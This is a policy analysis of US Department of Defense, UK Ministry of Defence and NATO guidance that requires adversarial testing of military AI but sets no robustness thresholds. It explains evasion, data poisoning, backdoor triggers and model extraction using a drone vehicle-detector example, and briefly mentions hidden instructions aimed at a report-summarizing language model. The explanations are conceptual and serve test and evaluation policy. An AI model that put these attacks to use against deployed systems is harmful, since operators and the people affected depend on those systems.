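# Why Defense AI Guidance Requires Adversarial Testing but Sets No Robustness Thresholds

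## What a robustness threshold is and how a requirement becomes a test

Adversarial robustness is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps performing when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. It matters to armed forces because an enemy who can fool a surveillance system or a targeting aid will probably try. American, British and NATO officials have published guidance directing military programs to analyze or test how an adversary could deceive or corrupt their AI. However, the main public documents do not set a robustness threshold, which is the minimum measured result under attack that a system must achieve to meet the requirement.

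### Three ways to attack a vehicle detector

Suppose a drone carries a camera and a detector, which is software trained on labelled photographs to mark vehicles in the video. An operator relies on the marks to decide where to look. An adversary can attack this detector in at least three ways.

Evasion means altering what the deployed detector senses so that it gives a wrong output. For example, a truck crew can paint a pattern on the roof or throw a net over the truck so that a drone's software fails to detect it, without ever touching the drone's computer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force, cites a well-known demonstration in which researchers altered stop signs and a classifier read them as speed limit signs.

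Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data that developers use to train, validate or test the model, for instance by adding mislabelled photographs to a public collection. The attacker can sometimes do this without breaking into a network. If the drone's owners retrain the detector on footage from the field, an adversary can stage scenes for the camera, and the owners then collect the bad data themselves. The worst variant is the backdoor, where the poisoned detector works normally until a vehicle appears with a particular mark, called the trigger. The National Academies committee considered it intractable to test against every possible trigger.

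In model extraction, the attacker copies the detector by feeding it many images, recording its outputs, and training a second model to reproduce them. This doesn't disrupt the drone's video, but the attacker can later use the copy to practice evading the detector, since attacks that work on one model often work on a similar one. A related attack, model inversion, reconstructs some of the training data from the model's outputs.

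(The vocabulary is not settled. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational and live fire testing of AI systems, "extraction" is among the things live fire testing must include, but the glossary defines it as retrieving information from data with AI techniques. A tester who took that definition literally would not know to check whether an enemy can copy the model.)

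The three attacks also require different measurements. For evasion, a tester would count the vehicles that the detector still finds. For poisoning, the tester would measure how far performance drops after an attacker corrupts some share of the training data, and for extraction, how closely a copy matches the original after a given number of queries. A single "robustness score" for the drone would therefore leave out most of this information.

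### Two sentences about the same detector

Suppose the requirement for the detector reads, "the program must assess adversarial threats." This is a process requirement, which means that someone must carry out an activity and document it, whatever the result. A tester checking compliance can determine only whether the program did an assessment. A detector that misses every truck covered with a net would still comply, as long as the program documented the assessment.

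Now suppose the requirement reads, "the detector must find at least 80% of vehicles under attack X, shown with 95% confidence." The tester stages attack X, counts the vehicles the detector finds, and can conclude either that the detector passed or that it has not been shown to meet the requirement. Requiring 95% confidence makes it unlikely that a detector below the 80% threshold will pass by luck. A detector with a true rate of only 78% would find 83 or more vehicles out of 100 about one time in seven, so a score of 83 would not be enough to pass.

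The second sentence is much better for a tester, but it is useless until a threat model defines attack X by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Finding 80% of trucks under netting that a crew improvised in an afternoon is different from finding 80% under a pattern that engineers optimized against a stolen copy of the detector. Passing a test against attack X is also little evidence of robustness to attack Y. The National Academies committee found that developers design defenses against known attacks, and that such defenses are not effective against novel ones.

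A detector that marks every rock and shed as a vehicle would find 100% of the vehicles and pass, despite its false alarms. Testers therefore separate recall, the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, from precision, the share of its marks that are real vehicles. The 80% sentence covers only recall. Which matters more depends on the mission. The same committee noted that a targeting application may need high precision at the expense of recall, while surveillance may need the reverse. So a sensible threshold has to be set for a particular system and mission.

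A third kind of rule falls between the two sentences: "testers must attack the detector with evasion and data poisoning, and report what happens." This is still a process requirement, but it is a demanding one and can produce a good measurement. It doesn't set in advance which measurement would be too low. Some of the American rules are of this kind, and they require testers to carry out the attack even though there is no passing score.

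### From policy to a fielding decision

Someone has to write a robustness threshold into the chain of documents that runs from department policy to the decision to give a system to troops. In the United States, the general policy for operational and live fire testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), approved by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent overseer of such tests. The instruction covers nearly everything the department buys, from missile defense to business software. It requires test planning to start early enough to inform "measurable and testable program requirements", but leaves others to decide what the measures should be.

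The next step is the program's own requirement. The service that wants the drone would write a capability document listing what the system must do. The most important entries are key performance parameters, which are attributes the program treats as essential, each with a threshold value. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), these parameters go into the capability document, while a separate program baseline records threshold and objective values (the objective is the better result the program hopes for) for cost, schedule and performance. If the 80% figure is to bind anyone, it most naturally belongs in the program's requirement.

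The Department of Defense recently changed who approves requirements. For 22 years, a council of senior officers validated the services' requirement documents under a joint process. A memo of August 20, 2025 ordered the end of that process, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The department's memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, directs the council to stop validating the services' documents as far as the law permits, and makes each service responsible for its own requirements. A working group that includes testers, users, intelligence staff and, where appropriate, AI specialists must confirm that the requirements are measurable, testable and achievable before it writes the test strategy.

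That strategy usually takes the form of a test and evaluation master plan. According to guidance reproduced in the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, the plan includes the thresholds from the capability document, so a threshold missing from that document will also be missing from the plan. The program manager and the working group prepare the plan. For programs on an oversight list, which includes the most expensive and militarily important ones, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve it. For other programs, the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program moves to its next phase, must approve it. Operational and live fire testing cannot begin until the plan is approved.

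The plan covers three kinds of testing:

- Developmental testing takes place during design and development, to find faults and check specifications. For the drone, engineers might run the detector on thousands of altered images. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) deals with this stage.
- Operational testing puts a production-like system in the hands of ordinary military users in realistic combat conditions, to judge whether it is fit for its mission. A drone crew would look for vehicles that an opposing force is trying to hide, and the company's engineers could help only as much as they would in a real deployment.
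- Live fire testing examines survivability and lethality against realistic threats. The threats now include cyberattacks and attacks on AI as well as munitions, so a test team might go after the detector's training data.

A requirement reaches the company that builds the detector through the contract. Under the Department of Defense's manual on test strategies, the request for proposals must include an early version of the strategy. The contract must give testers access to items such as the contractor's test data, documentation of the training data, metrics for testing the AI components, and the contractor's plans for fixing serious flaws that government testers find. The program manager leads this work, with advice from the test organizations. These terms are mostly rights of access, which let the government attack the detector but do not by themselves oblige the company to deliver one that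 withstands the attack. For that, the contract would need something like the 80% sentence. Without it, the government may well end up arguing over who pays for the repair.

After the tests, each service's operational test agency reports on whether the system is effective and suitable. The agency answers to the service chief rather than to the program manager. For programs on the oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also analyzes the system separately and reports to the Secretary of Defense, the milestone decision authority and the defense committees of Congress, among others. The reports contain findings and recommendations, but the testers don't decide whether to field the system.

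The milestone decision authority is normally the nearest American equivalent of a risk owner, the person who accepts, on the record, the risk that remains after testing. The Department of Defense's instruction does not define "risk owner". It sets one strict condition near the end of the process, which is that a major program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until the Director has submitted a report on initial operational testing. The report does not have to be favorable, so this is also a process requirement.

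If a requirement doesn't set a robustness threshold, later stages tend not to add one. Developers of military AI may repeat training until a model reaches the required performance metrics, and in the Department of Defense's AI test manual those metrics come from "the requirements management process". The National Academies committee made a similar point about the Air Force, whose existing tests can uncover an attack if it pushes performance below the required range. With no required range for performance under attack, testers can still report that a painted roof hid half the trucks and call the drone unfit for combat. But they would make that judgment after seeing the result, and the official who receives it has a schedule and a budget to protect.

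### Four explanations for the missing numbers

Four explanations for why the public documents contain no threshold seem worth testing. More than one could be true of the same program.

One explanation is that programs set the thresholds and policy was never meant to. A single passing score for every AI system the department buys would make little sense, because a vehicle detector and a tool that forecasts engine repairs face different enemies and do different amounts of harm when they fail. If this explanation is right, capability documents, test plans or contracts for real AI systems should contain values for performance under attack, and policy on other threats should also leave the values to programs. Evidence against it would include a program document with detailed accuracy figures and nothing about attacks, or a department-wide rule that fixes a number for some other hostile act.

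Another possible explanation is that the metrics are too immature to support a defensible threshold. The National Academies committee offers some evidence for this. It found that the benchmark datasets in current research are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that much of the research assumes an attacker has unimpeded access to the model, which a deployed Air Force system is unlikely to allow. The Department of Defense's AI test manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Cases where a system's score collapses when testers switch to a better attack would further support this explanation. Repeatable measurements against a narrow, well-specified attack would count against it, as would examples of officials in other fields setting thresholds with equally imperfect metrics.

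A third possibility is that the thresholds exist but are classified. A published figure for how often a detector fails under a given attack would help an enemy choose an attack, and the department's rules already require testers to follow classification guidance when they handle data and reports. Public documents would omit classified thresholds, so their absence there doesn't show whether they exist. A public reference to a classified annex with robustness criteria would be good evidence for this explanation. If auditors or test officials with access to program files said that no such criteria exist, that would be good evidence against it. Published thresholds for comparably sensitive weaknesses would also weaken it.

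Finally, drafters may fear legal liability. If a government writes "80% under attack" and then fields a detector that scores 60%, a plaintiff or prosecutor can cite the written standard against it. Evidence for this explanation would include drafting records, legal reviews or testimony showing that officials removed or resisted a number for that reason, or at least court cases that would make the fear reasonable. Legal protections for such decisions would count against it, as would numerical standards in other areas where the military faces similar exposure. The lack of numbers doesn't favor this explanation, because we would expect it under all four.

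## What the US documents require

The Pentagon's test manual specifically on AI requires live fire testers to carry out attacks on AI systems. Two other Pentagon test manuals require military programs only to "consider" such attacks, which is how people often summarize American policy as a whole. None of the three manuals sets a passing score for an AI system under attack.

The manuals differ mainly in their verbs. "Must" and "will" create a duty, "may" gives permission, and "consider" requires someone to think about an attack but not to try it. Even a mandatory test achieves little if nobody has to act on the result, so it also matters what the testers must do and who decides whether the outcome is good enough.

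### The AI test manual

The Department of Defense's AI test manual, number 5000.101, took effect on December 9, 2024. Its firmest rule about attacks is that live fire testing must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction." Interrogation means querying the system to get information out of it, which is also how an attacker would start copying a model. The glossary doesn't define "counter-AI techniques", so it is unclear whether the phrase adds another kind of attack or is a general name for the other four.

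For the vehicle detector, this means the testers have to try hiding trucks, corrupting training data and querying the model, not just write a memo about how an enemy might hide a truck. The manual lets them supplement live tests with simulation. But the rule doesn't specify how strong the attacks must be, how often the testers must repeat them, or what the attacker knows about the detector. A team that covered a few trucks with one crude net could plausibly claim to have included evasion.

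The rule is weaker for tests of the model outside the drone. The manual requires some testing of this kind, which "may" but need not include tracking the model's performance under adversarial attack. The rule is weaker because the manual directs operational and live fire testers to focus on the model as part of the whole system, in which an operator might notice a truck that the detector missed.

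Still, making the laboratory attacks optional has a drawback, because they are the cheapest way to get a precise measurement. If a field team hides 40 trucks and the detector finds 30, the score is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. If engineers run the detector on 4,000 altered images and it finds the truck in 3,000, the score is the same, but the range narrows to about 74% to 76%. (Both ranges are 95% confidence intervals, assuming that each truck or image is an independent trial.) The altered images may be less realistic than the trucks, so a program would ideally run both kinds of test.

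The manual is also much more concrete about accuracy, precision and recall than about robustness. An early paragraph lists all three, along with "robustness against adversarial inputs", as examples of performance that testers should evaluate. The glossary defines accuracy (the percentage of predictions that are correct), precision and recall, but has no entry for robustness. A program's test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall, and must explain how the program will derive additional metrics and tailor them to its own requirements and mission. A robustness metric would be one of these additional metrics, so each program has to work out its own, and would have little to tailor it to if its requirements never mention attacks.

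Some other rules in the manual could be mistaken for passing scores. Operational testers must define "adequacy criteria", but these measure the quality of the test, such as whether the test images resemble the places where the drone will fly. A test can meet them even if the detector performs badly. Test plans must also account for conditions, including malicious data poisoning, that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds". This rule depends on bounds that the manual leaves others to quantify.

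Testers must also keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the system copes with unfamiliar conditions such as fog. This is a sensible precaution but a poor substitute for testing with attacks, because an attacker would deliberately look for the system's weak points.

### What the AI manual leaves out

For now, the manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the detector did. It excludes reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures mature.

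So the manual covers the detector but not a language model that reads the drone crews' reports and writes a summary for the commander. An enemy might try to manipulate that model by hiding instructions in a message it reads. The live fire rule on evasion and poisoning would not require anyone to test whether this works.

The language model would still undergo some testing. The Department of Defense's general test policy, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires operational testers to evaluate a system against the relevant threats it can expect during its life. A clever test team could read this as covering hidden instructions, but the policy doesn't list AI attacks, so a team short of time could read it as covering only jamming and ordinary hacking.

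(The exclusion is also a bit untidy. Among the conditions that test plans must account for, the manual lists hallucinations, which it defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. That is mainly a problem with the generative systems that the manual excludes.)

The exclusion supports the immaturity explanation for generative AI, but it is weaker evidence about the detector. The manual describes supervised learning as the most mature area for these test procedures, yet there is no robustness threshold for it either. The procedures may still be too immature to support a threshold, but the department considers them good enough to make the attacks mandatory.

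### Where "consider" comes from

The common summary probably comes from a second Department of Defense manual, number 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which took effect on the same day. It covers everything from tanks to business software. An appendix lists parts of the "attack surface", the places where an attacker could get at a system. In the row for AI, testers should "consider" adversarial attacks on AI and data, such as data poisoning, and whether an attacker could alter the system's analytics.

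Most of the other rows use stronger verbs, such as "evaluate" for the tools in a software factory and "validate" for the protection plan for critical infrastructure. The AI manual requires live fire testers to follow manual 5000.99 and also to include the listed attacks, although someone who looked up AI in this manual alone would reasonably conclude that attacking it is optional. The weaker verb therefore matters mainly for systems that the AI manual excludes.

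Outside that row, manual 5000.99 is fairly demanding. The program's test working group must carry out a risk assessment that describes attack scenarios and recommends remedies and tests, and must update it at every acquisition decision. Operational testers must represent the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. The test plan should give the conditions and objectives of each planned attack. Together these rules require much of a threat model, and they should make the single crude net harder to justify.

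The manual is vague about how testers should measure an attack on AI. It has separate instructions for testing against four kinds of threat: physical weapons, cyberattacks, attacks using the electromagnetic spectrum, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It has none for attacks on AI. For cyberattacks, the plan must describe what access the attacker starts with. For jamming, testers must report the strength of the jamming relative to the signal and how long it takes to have an effect. For attacks on AI, testers don't have to report the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) or how many queries they needed to copy a model.

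The manual does use the word "threshold", but for a limit that testers discover. Testing should identify the "operational environment thresholds" at which a system can still operate, sometimes with a stated likelihood of success. For the detector, testers would cover more and more of the truck until the detector stopped finding it. The result would be very useful for setting a requirement, but the manual doesn't establish how much netting the detector has to cope with.

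One rule comes close to addressing the gap directly. It requires the working group to "identify weak or missing requirements" for survivability and to assess whether testers can evaluate the requirements "with statistical confidence". The program manager must then use these findings to write contract language and ensure the system is hardened against threats. If the drone's requirements include an accuracy figure for normal conditions but don't mention attacks, the working group should notice and report the omission.

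This rule fits the explanation that the department expects programs to set the numbers. It also means that the lack of a department-wide robustness threshold does not by itself excuse a program for having none. However, the manual doesn't specify how much hardening is enough. A program manager could respond to the working group's report by setting a numerical requirement or by adding another sentence about assessing threats.

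### The 2026 cyber manual

The newest of the three manuals, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), number 5000.103, uses the department's newer name, the Department of War. It took effect on February 25, 2026. It covers cyber testing during development and applies to both early prototypes and formal acquisition programs.

The cyber manual has a table similar to the one in the 2024 survivability manual, with a slightly longer row for AI. Testers should "consider" poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, and model extraction. The survivability manual does not list extraction. Neither table names evasion. The cyber manual probably omits it because physical evasion, such as covering a truck with a net, is not a cyberattack. However, the AI row also mentions "other attacks", which could include evasion.

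The word "consider" appears in a mandatory step, in which a cyber working group will use the table to characterize the system's attack surface, document potential weaknesses and draw a diagram of them. The group therefore has to do the analysis and record it, but it could decide that the risk of model extraction is low and leave it out of the test plan.

The manual forbids leaving a component out of a test plan, or changing the plan, because testers know the component will fail. The test team must run all the planned tests, even on systems with known weaknesses. This process requirement closes off an obvious way to hide bad results.

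The manual gives much less guidance on what counts as a bad result. The test team will evaluate its data "against cyber performance requirements". If the program's requirements don't mention model extraction, the team can report that it copied the detector in an afternoon, but it has no requirement to compare that result with. The cyber working group is supposed to prevent this earlier by helping to make requirements measurable and testable and recommending changes when they aren't.

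At the acceptance stage, the test team recommends whether the government should accept a product with vulnerabilities or send it back to the developer. The program manager, who must also keep the program on schedule and within budget, makes the decision.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input fall under a separate policy, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it was last updated in January 2023.

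The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the directive known to be in force at the start of this year, calls for testing to provide confidence that a weapon will work as intended against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures. An adaptive enemy who learns that a net no longer works will try paint, so a test with a fixed list of known attacks would not represent this enemy well. The directive therefore goes further than the AI manual, which lists kinds of attack but doesn't require the attacker to adjust to the defense. The manual also requires test plans to satisfy the directive where it applies.

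The directive doesn't put a number on "work as intended," though, so people can disagree about whether a system meets the standard. If an autonomous version of the drone picked the right target 19 times out of 20 while an enemy tried to fool it, some officials would say it worked as intended, while others would say that depends on what it hit the other time.

The department had considered enemy deception when it wrote the original directive more than a decade ago, but it still set a standard in words rather than numbers. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, quoted the directive as listing jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. The directive warned that such a failure could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning that the weapon damages people or objects its operators did not mean to target.

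The directive may already have changed. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the secretary of defense to issue an update within 90 days, by September 3, and to review the directive every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The update was still pending on July 24, according to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If the department met the deadline, a newer text has replaced the 2023 one, and its testing rules could be different.

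Annual reviews would remove one practical objection to a numerical standard. A robustness figure set in 2023 might be outdated by 2026 if attacks improved, which is a problem in a directive that changes once a decade. Officials could update the figure if they reviewed the directive every year, although they would still have to agree on it.

### The guidebooks and the AI office

The Department of Defense published two guidebooks with advice on developmental testing in 2025, one for AI in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. They don't have the force of the manuals (the September guidebook describes itself as "not a directive"), so if a guidebook suggested a passing score, a program could ignore it.

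The February guidebook helps explain why a passing score is hard to set. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable in practice, and small changes in the input can have a large effect, which evasion attacks exploit. It also says these problems make it hard to generalize from particular tests. This supports the explanation that the metrics are immature.

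The September guidebook recommends adversarial testing as one of its methods. It also describes the requirements that testers receive for autonomous systems as "often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined." Programs may well be the right place to set a robustness threshold, but the department's own test office reports that they often fail to write requirements that testers can use. That makes it harder to argue that the manuals can safely leave the numbers to programs.

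The February guidebook also leaves generative AI to later releases, so a developer testing the language model gets little help from it. The operational testers who follow can't rely on the AI manual either.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who leads the department's work on AI assurance, is probably best placed to fill these gaps. Under the AI manual, this officer issues guidance and best practices on testing AI. The officer also sets policy on how to define requirements for AI systems and make them testable, to put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. The definition of one of those principles, "Reliable", includes testing a system's security and effectiveness. The officer could therefore arguably use this power to tell programs what a robustness requirement must contain, even if programs still set the numerical threshold themselves.

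The office's test strategy frameworks, which have their own section in the February guidebook, are more limited. They are guidance, so they can help a program choose a test but can't require the system to pass it. The AI manual also refers testers to the office's Responsible AI Toolkit. By February 2026, the official in charge of this work was under the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, who also issued the cyber manual. That under secretary would have fewer offices to persuade if they wanted the same robustness metrics in both the AI guidance and the developmental test rules.

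### Who decides whether the result is good enough

If live fire testers hide 100 trucks under nets and the detector finds 55, the team has done what the AI manual requires on evasion and must report the result. The manual does not set a detection rate for passing or failing.

If the drone is on the oversight list, the test organization must send its final test plan to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at least 30 days before the test begins, and the test needs the Director's approval. The Director could reject a plan with unrealistically weak nets. This safeguard matters because an easy attack is the simplest way to get a good score. However, the Director can also approve exceptions to the AI manual for programs on the list, even for things the manual says they "must" do.

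After the test, the milestone decision authority, who receives the Director's report, makes the decision. When the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment is that authority, the Department of Defense's general test policy says the under secretary is to "consider" the test activities and reports in making risk decisions.

The manual requires testers to attack any AI system it covers. The common summary is partly right, but "consider" describes the later step, when an official uses the test report to decide how much risk to accept. That official may have good reasons to accept a weak result. The troops might need the drone urgently or have no other way to look for trucks. A robustness threshold would not necessarily prevent this, but the official would have to waive a written requirement instead of just weighing an unfavorable report.

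The table below compares the duties in the manuals, the directive and the guidebooks. It does not cover every US rule, because Congress can also add duties through each year's defense authorization act, and the department through its contracting rules.

| Document | Date | Duty concerning attacks on AI | Number set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 (update ordered June 2026) | Test that weapons work as intended against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures | Standard is in words |
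| Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Live fire testing must include poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction; tests of the model alone may include attacks | None |
| Department of Defense Manual 5000.99 | December 2024 | Consider attacks on AI and data; must identify weak or missing survivability requirements | None for AI attacks |
| Department of Defense guidebook on AI | February 2025 | Advice on developmental testing | Could not bind programs |
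| Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice that includes adversarial testing | Could not bind programs |
| Department of War Manual 5000.103 | February 2026 | Consider poisoning, altered analytics and model extraction when characterizing the attack surface | None for AI attacks |

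## What the UK and NATO documents require

The British rules require every project to set performance targets and show that its AI meets them. However, they don't clearly require a target for performance under attack, and they contain no robustness threshold of their own. The Pentagon's AI test manual, by contrast, requires live fire testers to attack a system but doesn't require anyone to set a target for the result. NATO's public principles are much shorter and leave most of the detail to member countries.

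The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its AI rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal rulebook better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. In Part 1, the directive, "must" marks a binding requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible.

The directive also covers more kinds of AI than the American manual does. Its first example of an in-scope system is object detection software for surveillance, so the vehicle detector qualifies. The scope includes reinforcement learning and AI for decision support, so it probably covers the language model that summarizes the drone crews' reports for a commander. The ministry excludes common office tools whose output poses little risk.

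### A duty to set targets

Paragraph 76 is the most relevant to thresholds. It requires projects to clearly define performance targets for their AI in its operating context, then demonstrate that the AI meets them to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

A project therefore has to choose two numbers, the target and the confidence. Suppose the target for the drone is to find 80% of trucks under a certain net, and the team tests the detector on 100 trucks. If each truck is an independent trial, the detector would have to find at least 84 to show with 80% confidence that it meets the target, 87 for 95% confidence, and 90 for 99%. A project might accept 80% confidence for a detector that only suggests where an operator should look, and require 99% for one that cues a weapon.

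The ministry doesn't specify either number. Paragraph 6 rules out a general scale of dependability and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Other paragraphs call for measurable requirements, but with the weaker verb "should." Under paragraph 148, every requirement "should" come with an explanation of how the project will demonstrate it, including meaningful measures of acceptable performance in testing and in operation.

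Paragraphs 76 and 77 come closest to giving a method for choosing a performance target. When AI replaces or assists an existing approach, the project must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the AI is "Globally At Least Equivalent". For example, if soldiers watching the raw video find 70% of netted trucks, the detector should find at least 70%.

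This is a sensible starting point, but it could fail badly against an enemy. Suppose soldiers find 90% of trucks, whether or not the trucks carry a special paint pattern. A detector finds 98% of ordinary trucks but only 20% of painted ones. If one truck in ten in the test is painted, the detector's overall score is 90.2%, slightly better than the soldiers'. If "globally" means on average, the detector passes. The enemy would then paint every truck, cutting the detection rate to 20%. A project using this method would need to compare the system with humans separately for each attack.

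### Duties concerning attacks

The directive deals with adversaries mostly in a different set of paragraphs:

- Paragraph 79: projects must analyze reasonable security threats and vulnerabilities for the intended operating context. The analysis should include the development environment, the supply chain and the sources of data.
- Paragraph 80: projects must put guards in place that give an appropriate level of confidence in the AI's security.
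- Paragraph 81: projects should make the attack surface as small as is reasonably practicable, and must report the known vulnerabilities that remain to the risk owner.
- Paragraph 82: projects must analyze the effects of reasonable failure modes, design them out where possible, and report the rest to the risk owner.
- Paragraph 197: security analysis must cover an adversary's attempts to interfere with the AI's performance, including misleading inputs, and the security of the data that developers use.
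- Paragraph 202: projects must document where all training and test data came from, partly to keep out vulnerabilities that an adversary has planted.
- Paragraph 209: assurance must cover the AI's behavior outside its design conditions wherever such excursions are reasonably likely. For many military systems, an adversary may cause them.

Under these duties, the drone project would have to consider nets, paint patterns and staged scenes, trace the source of its training photographs, and tell the risk owner about any weakness it found and couldn't fix. Most of this work is analysis and reporting. Unlike the American manual, none of these paragraphs specifies attacks that testers must carry out.

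Paragraphs 170 and 171, on verification, probably make some testing unavoidable. Paragraph 170 requires the project to demonstrate the AI across its design conditions, including realistic edge cases, and paragraph 171 requires it to demonstrate safe behavior when inputs fall outside those conditions. Netted trucks fall under paragraph 170 if the project includes them in the drone's design conditions, and under paragraph 171 if it doesn't. Paragraph 171 may be easier to satisfy, because a detector that marks nothing when a truck has an unfamiliar paint pattern could count as behaving safely even though it missed the truck.

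Paragraph 73 splits the ministry's reliability principle into "reliable", "robust" and "secure". "Robust" means that the AI responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design, such as unexpected fog, while protection against an adversary comes under "secure". A British project could therefore report good robustness without anyone having tried to fool the detector.

No paragraph explicitly requires a project to turn the threats it analyzes into targets. The duty to set targets can naturally be read to cover performance under attack, since paragraph 76 singles out targets relating to reliability, security is part of that principle, and a military drone's operating context includes an enemy. But a less careful project could set a 90% accuracy target for ordinary footage, write a separate threat analysis, and claim to have met both duties.

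The gap is most visible in paragraph 36, which covers civilian robots and autonomous systems that the armed forces buy. The project must identify how military conditions differ from those the designers intended, and must test the AI to understand any drop in performance. The ministry particularly emphasizes hostile action. If a commercial detector's accuracy falls from 95% on ordinary trucks to 40% on trucks under camouflage nets, the project must know this, but the paragraph sets no limit on how far accuracy may fall.

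### What the risk owner receives

The British system relies heavily on the risk owner. The directive requires projects to keep this person well informed, but some of its rules could give that person an overly optimistic picture.

One problem is that the project only has to report the vulnerabilities it knows about. A team that tests its detector against one crude net may have nothing to report, while a team that hires a good red team (testers who play the adversary) may have a long list, even though its detector could easily be the better one. A minimum standard for the attack would make the two teams' reports comparable.

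Another problem is that a project that has not tested its safeguards could get a more junior approver. Each project gives its uses of AI an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve them. "Minor" and "moderate" risks stay within the service or agency concerned, "major" and "severe" ones go to a department-wide body such as the investment committee, and "critical" ones go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. Under paragraph 88, the rating should reflect the risk that remains if the project's safeguards are "working as intended". Adversarial testing would show whether they work against a determined enemy, but without it a project could assume that they do and give itself a lower rating.

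Paragraph 206 of the directive forbids adopting an AI system if the difficulties of assuring it create too much risk. Paragraph 91 requires users to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until officials at the right level have reviewed it. These rules are stricter than anything in the American manuals about a bad test result, but they still depend on someone having decided what risk and behavior are acceptable.

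Paragraph 17 allows for AI applications that may be unable to meet all the requirements, and paragraph 18 requires these projects to assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Organizations that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

### The ministry's reasons

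The directive contains several reasons for avoiding detailed prescription, though none is specifically about robustness thresholds.

The most relevant phrase seems to be in paragraph 206, where the ministry calls it "neither possible nor appropriate" to be prescriptive about how projects should handle the differences between assuring AI and assuring traditional software, such as AI's less precise requirements and less predictable behavior. The ministry's reason is the breadth of technologies and development methods. That reason would also count against a single passing score for all military AI, but not against one for detecting vehicles under a specified net.

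The ministry argues more broadly in the cover note that compliance with policy and ethics depends on how a system does something rather than on what it does, so officials can't draw up a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. Of two drones with the same job, one could comply and the other fail to because of choices their developers made. This is a good argument against approving "vehicle detectors" as a category, but a weaker one against thresholds, because a test score is evidence of how a particular detector works.

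Paragraph 50 gives a more practical reason, which is that teams have to balance the ethical principles against each other, and the right balance differs from one use to another. Paragraph 207 adds that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable. A crew that watches the same road all day can tolerate a detector that misses a truck in some frames, but one that passes over only once may not be able to.

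These reasons mostly support the explanation that projects, not policy, should set the numbers. The cover note also gives some support to the immaturity explanation, since it describes the ministry's understanding of AI risks and assurance standards as still evolving. But the directive requires performance targets from projects now, so the ministry evidently didn't think AI was too immature to measure at all.

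### Turning the directive into practice

If projects are to set robustness thresholds, they need people who can choose and test them. The best official evidence on whether they have such people is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarizes statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers. Seventeen organizations have appointed one of these officers, including the army, navy and air force, the procurement agency and the nuclear weapons establishment. Each officer oversees AI governance in their organization and submits an annual statement that must be backed by auditable evidence.

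The officers do not test, certify or assure individual systems. Their statements can show that the air force has a process for assessing its drones, but not that a particular drone can find a truck under a net. The Ministry of Defence says its implementation of responsible AI is at a "formative stage" and that it is still turning high-level policy into usable guidance for specific systems. Every statement identified the supply of suitably qualified people as the most significant challenge.

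The report is the organizations' own upbeat account, so its admissions are probably more informative than its praise. It contains no figures on how many AI systems have performance targets, let alone targets for performance under attack, so we can't tell from it whether projects are following paragraph 76.

Contracts are another weak point. Paragraph 200 of the directive requires teams to make suppliers demonstrate their competence to deliver AI to a suitable level of confidence. But the officers reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms, and some organizations lack the experience to be well-informed customers. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the think tank CSIS, adds that the ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property and technical data suit patents and designs better than training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make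 up a model). This affects attack testing because a red team with the detector's weights can usually build a much stronger attack than one that sees only its outputs.

The same CSIS analysis cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI expertise had limited influence on purchasing decisions. A procurement officer who knows little about AI could copy an 80% target into a contract but might not notice that the supplier had chosen the easiest possible net.

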